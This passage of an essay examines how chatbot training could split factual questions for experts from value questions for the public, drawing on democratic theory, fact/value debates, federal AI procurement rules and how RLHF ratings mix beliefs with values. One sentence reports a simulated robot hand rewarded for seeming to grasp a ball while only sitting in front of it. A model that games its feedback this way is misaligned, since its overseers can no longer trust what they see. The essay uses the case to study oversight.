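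Dewey would probably have objected more to the lack of an actual conversation than to the tutoring. On Brown's reading, Kitcher accepts rule by an elite as long as it comes close to what the ideal conversation would endorse, whereas Dewey would have preferred real engagement even if its results were further from that ideal. Brown calls this a tension rather than a contradiction, because Kitcher shares Dewey's view that democracy is more than votes and elections. The panels and polls narrow the gap, though Kitcher treats them as a way of approximating the ideal. On Dewey's view, a developer who never convened a panel because they could predict its verdict perfectly would lose part of what made the verdict valuable.

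### Choosing aims and trusting others with the means

Christiano's plan relies on real votes, so most of Keren's objections don't apply to it. Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them precisely enough to guide policy, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. The aims can include rights as well as results, but they can't conflict with the values that democracy itself depends on. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) accepts that some people are better than others at choosing aims, but argues that a society with many different outlooks can't agree on who they are.

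In practice, citizens would mostly choose between packages of aims prepared by parties and civic groups rather than write the list themselves, as Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*. Those parties and groups have to keep up with changes in what people value or lose their support. Christiano relieves citizens of the rest of the work for the same reason Lippmann gave, that they don't have the time.

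Citizens then need some assurance that the experts are pursuing the chosen aims. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija 2015) describes the four checks Christiano relies on. The first is solidarity, meaning that people can rely on experts who share their political outlook. The second is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a politician or journalist, who can explain some of it to everyone else. The third is competition between experts attached to rival parties, who will look for evidence that their opponents ignored. The fourth is sanctions. Experts who prove incompetent or unfaithful lose their reputations, political support or posts.

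The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that this is enough. In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he contrasts Christiano's citizens with a yacht owner, who leaves the sailing to a captain but can see whether they have arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. Voters cannot judge their government this way. If they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles over the next four years, the party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in terrible conditions. Telling which requires the social science that Christiano says citizens lack. If they could reliably pick out the experts who know the answer, they would hardly need Christiano's scheme.

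Christiano concedes that the model "seems incomplete" if citizens have no reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing their aims. But he denies that they need to understand the evidence themselves. People can drive safely because a mechanic has checked their car, though few could explain what the mechanic did. Voters use similar shortcuts when they follow a party, newspaper or well-informed friend, and Christiano thinks the quality of these shortcuts depends on institutions. For example, union members pick up information about law and policy at work, and studies have found that US legislators represent people of different incomes more equally in districts with strong unions. He also points to the effects of giving excluded groups the vote. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 benefited both Black southerners and many poor white people.

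These examples show that people can benefit from a vote without knowing much social science. But those voters chose between candidates who offered policies as well as aims, so their success is weak evidence of how voters would fare if they chose only aims. The comparison with the mechanic is also a little generous, because a driver soon finds out if the brakes don't work, while voters may not find out so quickly if a policy doesn't.

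Prijić-Samaržija sees a related danger in Christiano's plan, that citizens would end up obeying experts blindly. She proposes that citizens should have evidence that the checks on the experts work, though they needn't follow the experts' reasoning. This demand is easier to meet and doesn't require citizens to work out what would have happened to unemployment under another party.

Brennan also doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims, citing the many university students who can't grasp the basics of political philosophy even with their grades at stake. But failing an exam on theories of justice is poor evidence that someone can't decide how many wasted nights in hospital are worth one emergency caught. Brennan's point about packages of aims is better. A voter choosing between a party that favors economic growth and one that favors the environment needs to know roughly how much of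 one must be given up for the other, which is a factual question. Ivanković adds that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so whoever words the packages has some influence over which aims win.

Hanson would replace the experts with a betting market. Under "futarchy", which he proposes in a manifesto of that name, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps national income plus health, leisure or equality. Speculators then bet on what that measure will be if a proposed policy passes and what it will be if the policy doesn't, and bets on the condition that isn't met are called off. If speculators clearly expect the policy to raise welfare, it becomes law. Hanson wouldn't put known experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon no longer be the people who know most, whereas a market pays anyone who can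 correct it. His evidence includes orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of printer sales. He also mentions markets that beat opinion polls, a comparison that the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), found a little misleading because a poll is a snapshot and not a forecast. Printer sales are also much easier to define and count than a nation's welfare. Projects such as Butter have built versions of futarchy for online organizations governed by members' votes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cautions that a handful of people might determine the values built into a particular market, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

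### From research budgets to chatbot replies

All three plans are for agendas and policies, which a society settles a few at a time. Training a reward model requires judgments on thousands of individual replies, and no panel could receive tutoring, deliberate and vote on each one. Hanson faced a smaller version of this difficulty, since a single stadium has no noticeable effect on national welfare. His longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, suggests one general policy of approving any stadium that markets expect to improve some narrower measure, such as the welfare of its region. Division by level does much the same for a chatbot, since the public endorses the chatbot's objectives once and the experts' rules then cover every reply.

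Individual replies will still raise some value questions. A user with a sore chest may mention that an ambulance would cost them a month's rent, or that they have gone to the emergency department three times this month for nothing. The public's objectives may not cover either case, and whoever applies the rules will have to decide. Kitcher's citizens see the finished agenda before they vote on it. In a similar last step for chatbots, a panel would see a sample of the replies the rules produce, along with the experts' estimates of their likely effects, and could send the rules back.

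Such a panel would also make Kitcher's idea of matching results easier to use. A developer can ask forty tutored citizens to judge two hundred replies and count how often its raters or reward model match the citizens' judgments, whereas nobody can compare a national research agenda with the choices of ideal deliberators. A high score would show agreement with forty real people after a few days of teaching. Larroulet Philippi's objection would still apply to a developer that claimed to know what an ideally informed public would want.

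Brennan's objection is somewhat weaker here because a developer can run an experiment that a government can't, since no country could put the Full Employment Party in charge of half its economy and the party's rivals in charge of the other half. The developer can apply a cautious rule to a random half of its users and a less cautious rule to the rest, then compare how many in each group went to hospital and how many needed to. It would be hard to find out what happened to users after they closed the chat, because the developer may not know and may not want to publish it.

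Christiano's checks would be harder to reproduce in AI oversight. An opposition party has its own economists, who can study the same public statistics as the governing party's. But doctors hired by a developer to write its chatbot's rules answer to the developer, and outside doctors can't test the hired doctors' predictions without access to the conversations and some record of what the users did next.

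## Sorting questions into factual and evaluative ones

Before a developer can send factual questions to doctors and evaluative ones to a panel of citizens, someone has to sort them. Some questions are easy to sort. How many people with a sore chest have a clot in the lung is a factual question, and how many unnecessary nights in hospital are worth one clot found early is an evaluative one. But raters rarely get questions this clear. They usually get a reply and a word such as "harmful", "misleading" or "safe", and have to judge whether the word fits.

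### Three jobs a rater can do

Coyne sorts questions by the purpose of the rater's answer. Some raters apply the designers' judgment to replies the designers have no time to read. A designer who disagrees with such a rater can overrule them, since the aim is to reproduce the designer's view. OpenAI's researchers worked this way in 2022 when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

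Other raters give the designers evidence about the world, such as whether a dose is right, or about a community, such as whether people there would find a joke offensive. A pharmacist's opinion of the dose is better evidence than a layperson's, but a few hundred well-chosen members of the community would probably judge the joke's offensiveness there better than any pharmacist.

Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are. They don't have to claim their answer is the right one, just as a legislature doesn't when it passes a budget, and their decision gives the company a direct reason to act. Coyne thinks a lone rater couldn't have this authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to respect their decision.

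Each role calls for different raters, instructions, checks and ways of combining the answers:

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers | A yes or no is usually enough |
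| Evidence about the world | People with expertise in the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether the raters agree | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is no test, because the community may be divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a representative of the community, how would you weigh helpfulness against harm? | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers will do | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

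The division proposal combines expert evidence about the world with public authority over values, and disagreement needs almost opposite treatment in each. If doctors keep disagreeing about a dose, at least some of them are wrong, and dropping the dissenters might improve the panel. Doing the same to a panel of citizens would ruin it, because citizens who keep disagreeing about caution may be representing the public faithfully.

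To choose among the roles, Coyne looks at the standard behind the question. Some standards don't depend on what anyone believes, so a question such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose calls for evidence about the world. Other standards come from a community's beliefs or values, so deciding whether an expression is offensive calls for evidence about that community. Sometimes no standard settles the matter and reasonable people still disagree. Either the designers or the public may then decide, and Coyne doesn't automatically prefer the public. A company has some right to shape its own product, and leaving the decision with the company keeps it clear who is to blame when things go wrong. But high-impact decisions have a better claim to legitimacy if a representative body makes them.

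### Who won in 2020, and whether to answer

The question about a medication dose is the most clearly factual of Coyne's four example tasks, though slightly less so than he suggests. The correct dose of many drugs is the one that best balances relief against side effects, and patients differ on how much nausea they will put up with. A dose ten times too high is still wrong for every patient.

Raters can provide evidence of a community's standards on offensive words from popular music, but they can't determine which community's standards should count when the song, the user and the company come from different countries.

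Coyne would treat the model's tone, excited or neutral, as a matter of style and leave it to the designers, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. That seems right for a recipe. But an excited warning about chest pain might send thousands of frightened people to hospital, and they could fairly object if the company treated the tone of that warning as a matter of style.

The fourth task is to decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is an objective fact here, but he assigns the task to public authority because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. These positions are consistent because the task contains two questions. The first is who won, and the answer is Joe Biden regardless of what any panel decides. The second is whether a company's product should tell people so when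 they ask, which is a question about how the product should behave.

Elsewhere in the paper, Coyne describes political controversies more loosely, as cases where there seems to be no fact of the matter or, if there is one, reasonable people disagree about it. This description fits the question of whether abortion should be legal much better than it fits an election result. If disagreement were enough to let the public decide a factual question, a determined campaign of denial could open any fact to public decision. The safer reading lets the public decide whether the model answers but not what the answer is, so a panel could choose a refusal but not the answer "Donald Trump won".

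Even this limited choice depends on facts. Someone who asks who won an election and gets a refusal may conclude that the result is in doubt, and researchers could test how often this happens before the panel decides. The panel would also do better to set one policy for all elections, such as answering once the official results are final, because if it voted on each election separately, every member would know which party a refusal helped.

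### Words that describe and judge at once

The election example can be split into a factual and an evaluative part because "who won" and "should the model answer" are separate questions. It is harder to split a single word that both describes and evaluates. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), drew attention to such words, including "treachery", "brutality" and "courage", which philosophers call thick terms. Whether someone has been brutal depends on what they did, so people can apply the word correctly or incorrectly, but calling an act brutal normally also condemns it. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate while describing very little.

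Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, thought that a thick term like "cruel" has a descriptive part, roughly that someone causes deep suffering, and a separate part that expresses disapproval. If so, experts could judge whether the description applies, and the public could judge whether to disapprove. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the descriptive part doesn't pick out the right cases. Surgeons who operated before anesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who leads a gifted young person into dissipation to stop them from ever using their talent may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. Knowing which cases count as cruel requires understanding what people find objectionable about cruelty.

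The words on rating forms also mix fact and value. A reply can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Researchers can test what readers believe after reading it, but someone has to decide which false beliefs matter enough to call the reply misleading. "Safe" also includes a value judgment, though less obviously, because every medicine and machine carries some risk, and calling one safe means treating that risk as acceptable.

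A mixed claim is one that evidence can support or undermine, although at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova gives the example of research on well-being. Suppose researchers report that long commutes lower people's well-being. They can measure commutes and survey commuters, but first they have to decide whether well-being means feeling cheerful, being satisfied with one's life or having what a person needs. In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, Elliott and Richards note that arguments about such value-laden terms are in some respects deeper than the more familiar argument about the consequences of scientific error. Error matters less as the evidence improves, but even perfect data on commuters wouldn't show what well-being is.

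Mixed claims are common in medicine, economics and education, which people often ask chatbots about. One example is "Raising the minimum wage helps low-paid workers." If most workers gain and a few lose their jobs, economists can count both groups, but whether the policy "helps" depends on how one weighs the losses against the gains.

### Splitting "harmful health advice"

Suppose a rating form asks whether Reply B, which told the user with the sore chest that a strained muscle was likely, is harmful health advice. Separating the factual part of this question from the evaluative part would start with counting outcomes. Imagine that 10,000 such users receive Reply B and that six of them have a clot and stay home, though Reply A would have sent them to hospital that night. Reply B also spares 5,000 others a needless visit. Doctors and researchers could in principle establish these numbers,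 and the public could then decide whether six delayed diagnoses are too many.

However, the figures depend on several choices made before the counting began. They include delayed diagnoses and needless visits but leave out fright, lost wages and longer waits for other patients in a crowded emergency department. They compare Reply B with Reply A, but Reply B might have prevented harm relative to a web search or no reply. They also count every user who stayed home against the reply, including any who skipped the list of warning signs. Experts can't settle these choices by studying the data more closely, because the choices determine which data to study.

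The public could settle these value questions in advance. A panel might list the outcomes that count as harm, choose the comparison and set a limit of, say, five delayed diagnoses per 10,000 users. Doctors could then apply the label without consulting anyone's values, and Reply B would fail. This would be enough for many purposes.

The definition still leaves open the cases the panel didn't foresee. A reply might be medically perfect but so contemptuous that an anxious user never asks about symptoms again. Another might give a dying person accurate odds they hadn't asked for. Neither reply breaks the five-in-10,000 limit, yet many people would call both harmful. To decide whether the definition should cover them, someone has to consider what the ordinary word "harmful" was for, which requires understanding why people mind being harmed. Any finite definition will probably miss a case like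 this eventually, although a good one may cover thousands of replies first.

### A line that needn't be sharp

Defenders of the division proposal can grant nearly all of this. Putnam himself accepted a distinction between facts and values but objected to treating it as a dichotomy, in which every statement falls wholly on one side. Similarly, people can usefully distinguish children from adults without supposing that a child becomes an adult at a precise moment.

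The sociologist Allan Mazur gave a more practical version of the reply in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (1981), a chapter based on an article he wrote with the scientists Andrew Marino and Robert Becker. He thought critics had confused matters by demanding a total separation, when it is enough to remove the blatant value statements. Values can stay mixed in with the facts if all sides share them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision. In his example of a nuclear power plant, the factual question is how many cancers a year the plant will cause, and the value question is how many cancers people should accept in exchange for the electricity. The factual question assumes that cancer is bad, but neither side disputes that.

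One way to sort rating questions is to ask whether people who accept the same evidence but want different things would give different answers. A reply that tells users to ignore sudden breathlessness is harmful on anyone's values, so doctors can label it harmful. But people with different values may disagree about whether a reply is harmful if it risks six delayed diagnoses to avoid 5,000 needless visits, so the developer should break that question up or ask the public.

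A weakness of the test is that a value may look shared only because the people who reject it weren't consulted. Most doctors and engineers may agree that a longer life is better than a shorter one with fewer treatments, but some patients disagree. A developer could reduce the problem by first trying the question on a varied sample and looking for disagreement that reflects what people want. Coyne's point about divided communities applies here too, though, since the raters' disagreements would then be the useful part of the data.

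Philosophers of science have similarly debated whether scientists should keep social and ethical values out of their conclusions. Elliott and Richards report wide agreement that this ideal is untenable, along with several recent attempts to revive it. Some of its defenders argue that people with different values need a source of information they can all rely on. Supporters of the division proposal can use this argument without accepting the full ideal. Citizens who distrust one another's politics find an estimate of missed clots more useful if they know nobody adjusted it to favor a cautious chatbot.

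### The science court and the power lines

In the 1960s and 1970s, several Americans tried to create an institution that would separate factual questions from evaluative ones. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court, and a presidential task force developed the idea in 1976. Scientists on opposite sides of a public controversy would submit factual statements with supporting documents. A referee would identify the statements both sides accepted and try to narrow the remaining differences. Scientist-judges would then hear arguments on the statements still in dispute and rule only on those, leaving policy to elected officials. The United States never established such a court.

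Mazur worried about the referee, not the logic or the judges, because the referee would have to get usable statements out of people who often disliked one another. Experts in a heated controversy tend to word their claims so that nobody can refute them. One opponent of supersonic aircraft wanted a court to consider whether the planes would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which any reduction above zero would confirm. The opposite difficulty arises if someone alleges that apple juice is harmful, since its makers can't check every conceivable illness. If the judges didn't reject the claim outright, people might worry about apple juice for no reason.

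Mazur tested whether a referee could cope by acting as one in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in upstate New York. He wrote to Marino and Becker, who thought the lines' electric and magnetic fields might be dangerous, and to four experts who thought they weren't. The two sides had argued since 1974 with almost no direct contact. Marino and Becker began with three statements: that such fields can have biological effects on people, that the lines are likely to have them, and that nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless. The other experts objected that the statements were too vague to test.

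According to the revised list, which was much better, people exposed to a 765,000-volt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, nerve and heart function, and behavior. The list included measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. One opposing expert still found it almost impossible to judge, but two others thought it specific enough to disagree with. The exchange also corrected Marino and Becker's belief that one opponent considered biological effects impossible. He told Mazur that he didn't.

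This is decent evidence that a patient referee can turn a quarrel into testable claims, though it comes from one dispute conducted by letter. The drawback is that the list lost the word "nonhazardous", and with it the question that worried people living near the lines. A court might have found that exposed people reacted slightly more slowly without anyone deciding whether that was a hazard.

The case never reached a hearing because, once the statements were ready, the experts who defended the power lines refused to take part. One said a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another feared that an untried court might "go wrong". Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals. Farmers were also objecting that utility companies could force them to sell land, and no finding about blood pressure would have addressed that complaint.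 Mazur still thought a credible report would help people who hadn't yet taken a side, but the trial stopped before it could produce one.

### From separate stages to joint deliberation

US regulators drew a similar line with more success. In 1983, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The committee told agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. Assessment had four steps: finding out whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and what this implies for the population. Management meant deciding what to do, taking account of costs, law and politics.

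The committee thought that assessment involved judgment too. Scientists have to decide, for instance, whether to count benign tumors along with malignant ones, and how to estimate the effects of small doses on people from those of large doses on rats. The evidence often can't settle these questions, and some choices are more protective than others. The committee wanted agencies to write down their general approach in advance so that nobody could adjust it to get a convenient answer in a particular case. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate organization, because assessors need to know which decisions their work will inform.

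By 1996, another National Research Council committee thought that this left the public out for too long. Its report, *Understanding Risk*, recommended that scientists, officials and the people affected deliberate together from the start, including about what the problem is and which harms to study. They would use analysis to inform their deliberation and decide together what further analysis was needed. Early participation matters because even the choice of a measure can depend on people's interests. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Both figures are correct, but a mining company and a miner would have good reasons to prefer different ones.

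Mills makes a similar recommendation for different reasons in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*. He argues that even reading an instrument takes trained judgment, because an expert has to decide whether the instrument is working well enough to trust. Deciding what to do with the results also takes the judgment of people outside the field, who may include engineers, lawyers and local residents. His argument supports deliberation, but much of it is about skill rather than values, and a technician's skill at sensing that a meter is faulty gives the public no reason to overrule the technician.

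Under the 1983 approach, doctors would estimate the effects of each chatbot reply and then give the figures to the public. Under the 1996 approach, citizens would first help decide whether to count fright and lost wages among the effects. This would address most of the hidden choices in the attempt to split "harmful health advice", but it would take longer, and the experts could steer the citizens, as Kitcher's tutors could.

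### A legal test of truth and neutrality

The most prominent current attempt to write the line between factual and evaluative questions into law is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual prompts truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

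The order requires developers to keep their own answers to contested value questions out of the model, or at least to disclose them, whereas the division proposal would have the public settle those questions. Vendors can meet this requirement by, for example, publishing the instructions that steer a model. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it expresses reluctance to regulate models sold to anyone else. These limits partly answer the objection that a government is dictating what counts as ideology.

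One of the order's examples fits the truth-seeking principle well. An AI model asked for pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders changed their race or sex, and any historian could confirm the errors. Another model's answer, that a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, was a value judgment, though almost everybody would reject it.

The difficulty comes with the order's description of DEI, which lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. Both terms mix facts and values. Many people use them to condemn, and a supporter of the order can fairly complain about a model that brings them up unasked. But researchers also test hypotheses that involve them. If an official asks why two groups die of heart disease at different rates, unequal treatment by doctors is one possible cause, along with income, diet and smoking. Leaving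 it out could breach the order's first principle, but including it might look like a breach of the second. The order has no rule for which principle takes priority.

Later documents kept the factual principle largely intact, but each changed the neutrality principle. The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11, about three weeks after the order's deadline. It repeats the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for more, such as results from testing the model with matched political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

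The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, then drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The February draft brought DEI back and dropped the exception for judgments that users ask for or can see, which made it stricter than the order. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to later wording, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed points.

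The version that took effect on October 19, 2026, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" toward factual accuracy. However, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, so it may still check for neutrality that contractors no longer have to promise. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the clause may change again.

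On October 20, the Pentagon instead sent its buyers templates for writing both principles into contracts and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Its departments may adapt the wording to each purchase, so a company selling one model to several agencies could face different definitions of what the model must not express. None of these documents shows how often a model has violated either principle, so it is too early to tell whether the requirements have changed what models write.

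### Who sorts the questions

Whoever labels a question as factual or evaluative decides who has a say in the answer. For example, a developer might call how cautious a chatbot should be about chest pain a clinical matter and hire doctors to decide it. The doctors may be used to avoiding lawsuits or protecting crowded emergency departments, and their habits would become the chatbot's policy without the public learning that there was a choice. Labels can also exclude experts. If an official classes research on unequal medical treatment as ideology, the researchers' evidence may never reach users who ask about the subject.

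People in a dispute know this and choose labels accordingly. Mills observes that opponents of pandemic lockdowns often claimed there was no evidence that lockdowns worked, when they could have argued that lockdowns restricted liberty too much. Supporters of lockdowns often spoke as if science alone settled the policy. Both sides preferred the factual label because it seemed to leave the other side without a reply.

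No group is obviously entitled to do the sorting. Experts may not notice the values they share with their colleagues, citizens may not see that a question they want to vote on already has an answer, and developers have an interest in the outcome. Coyne warns that a company can advertise its raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while still steering them. Some of the responsibility for harm then appears to pass to the raters, although the company has kept most of the control.

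The developer could reasonably publish how it sorted the questions and let both experts and citizens challenge the sorting. A doctor could object that the panel is voting on a matter of fact, and a citizen could object that a medical rule depends on a choice about how cautious to be. Questions that drew objections from both sides would go to a joint discussion of the kind the National Research Council recommended in 1996. Someone would still have to rule on the objections, and it would probably have to be someone other than the developer for the objections to have much effect.

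GSA's February draft would have allowed sorting to happen out of public view. The government could have tested a model for ideological content with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose the questions or methods. The draft also barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. For federal users, the government would therefore have settled the question about refusals that Coyne leaves to the public.

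Developers can also leave factual and evaluative questions unsorted. When Anthropic's researchers collected ratings for a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. This was sensible because they wanted to test a training method, not define the words. But a rater who marked a reply as harmful might have meant that it was medically wrong, that it took too great a risk or that most people would dislike it, and the developer would have received the same mark in each case.

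## What a single rating mixes together

The developer has to guess what a rater meant even when the question is simpler than whether a reply is harmful. Suppose a rater is asked which reply to the user with the sore chest is better, and picks Reply A, which advises going to the emergency department. The rater may think an emergency is likely, or may think it unlikely but too terrible to risk. Konya and colleagues call this merging of what people want with what they predict "normative-empirical conflation".

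In their example, a member of the public called Alice compares replies to someone in a health crisis. She only wants the person to survive, so she prefers the reply she thinks makes that more likely. But she has no medical training, doesn't know the whole story and can't foresee how advice might backfire. She may therefore vote for the more dangerous reply, and training on her vote would work against her own goal.

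### Wants multiplied by predictions

Konya and colleagues write a rater's approval of an output as a sum over possible futures:

approval = sum over futures of (how much the rater wants the future × how far the rater thinks the output changes its probability)

In symbols, φ(h, a) = Σ_f φ(h, f) · Δp_h(f | a), where h is the rater, a is the output and f is a possible future. The first factor is a value and the second is the rater's own prediction, which can be wrong.

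In the sore chest example, if the user does whatever the reply recommends and the hospital catches any emergency, the only bad outcomes are a needless visit and a missed emergency. A needless visit counts as a loss of 1, and a missed emergency as a loss of L, where L is the number of needless visits the rater would accept to avoid missing one emergency. If the rater thinks the chance of an emergency is p, waiting has an expected loss of pL and "go now" has an expected loss of 1 − p, so "go now" is better if pL > 1 − p.

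| Rater | Chance of an emergency (p) | Cost of missing one (L) | pL | 1 − p | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30 | 1.50 | 0.95 | Go now |
| 2 | 30% | 5 | 1.50 | 0.70 | Go now |
| 3 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Wait |

Raters 1 and 2 cast the same vote but disagree about both the facts and the values. Rater 3 shares Rater 1's factual estimate and Rater 2's values but votes against both raters.

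This matters once someone learns the facts. If doctors establish that 5 percent of such users have an emergency, Rater 2 should switch, and a 2–1 vote for going becomes a 2–1 vote for waiting. If the true figure is 30 percent, all three should choose "go now", which means the raters disagreed about medicine rather than caution, as it had seemed. A developer who has only the votes can't tell which way a correction would move them. The reward model will score Reply A about 0.7 points higher, the gap at which two raters in three prefer it, whether the votes came from caution or from a mistake.

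The formula slightly idealizes how people rate replies. Few people make this calculation for their fortieth pair, and Konya and colleagues accept that some preferences reflect only superficial liking. A rater may also reject a reply because it is condescending or dishonest, regardless of what happens to the user afterward. One can count "the user was lied to" as part of a future, but then a vote could mean even more things.

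Mistaken beliefs have affected real training. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened instead of what the robot did. This is sensible, but the developer first has to find out what the rater believed.

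### What choices can't reveal

A developer can't tell whether a rater overestimates the risk of an emergency or cares more about missing one by collecting more votes on cases like these. The developer could show the same rater many users with different symptoms and find the level of risk at which the rater switches from "wait" to "go now". But a rater who always doubles the odds of an emergency will vote exactly like one who judges the odds correctly and cares twice as much about missing one.

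Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a gain depends on how the world turns out. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and who privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. Economists usually infer beliefs from bets, but money would mean more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. If an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to her, she would bet like someone who values money equally either way and thinks the chance of recovery is 25 percent.

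*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that one can pick any probability strictly between 0 and 1, adjust the values to compensate, and still predict the same choices. Leonard Savage, a founder of decision theory, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

Some theorists deny that this is a problem, since a wrong split between beliefs and values still predicts people's choices perfectly well. Tsakas replies that people often want the belief for its own sake. Someone investing in property asks an expert where house prices are heading, not whether the expert plans to buy a house. A developer who only wants to predict ratings can ignore the problem, but one who wants to replace the public's medical guesses with doctors' estimates needs the beliefs themselves, as the investor does.

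Tsakas's solution is to ask the woman about something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband has an even chance of receiving either a new drug or a placebo. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she no longer cares which he received, so her bets on which it was reveal what she believes. If she puts the chance of the placebo at 25 percent given that he recovers and at about 56 percent given that he doesn't, the laws of probability imply that she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug. The method is ingenious, but a developer is unlikely to use it for thousands of ratings. It is easier to ask a rater directly how likely an emergency is, since a stranger has little reason to lie about it.

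Even accepting that answer requires an assumption about raters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on such assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes every bias, oversight and false belief. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what the person wants. For any reward function, some planner would produce the same behavior, if only by ignoring the reward.

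When this many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but here that makes things worse. One very simple account is that the person wants nothing and behaves that way anyway. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do and are perfectly rational. A third is that they hate everything they do and are as bad as possible at getting what they want. A realistic account, with ordinary human wants and biases, is more complicated than any of these. It is also about as complex as its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends on the programming language, so they offer part of this argument as only semi-formal.

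On the reversed account, a rater who votes "go now" wants the user to die and thinks hospitals kill people. Nobody takes this seriously, because people assume that raters generally want strangers to live. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and say that nobody can derive them from observation alone. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions, which makes the result less alarming for a developer than it sounds. But assuming that raters generally want strangers to live doesn't help a developer distinguish Rater 1 from Rater 2, who are both decent.

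A developer can also change what raters know or what the question asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people compared short drives in a game where a vehicle earned points for coins and for reaching a goal. People could judge a drive by the points it collected or by how good its decisions were. When the researchers displayed the figures for one of these standards, or trained people to apply it, the votes moved close to that standard, even though the game's scoring hadn't changed. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, and only in some settings.

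Raters could likewise judge Reply B by how the user's night turned out or by whether the advice was sensible given what anyone knew at the time. If the developer showed the doctors' 5 percent figure beside the replies, raters who believed it would differ mainly in L. Some wouldn't believe it, so the developer would still have to ask.

### Five scores instead of one

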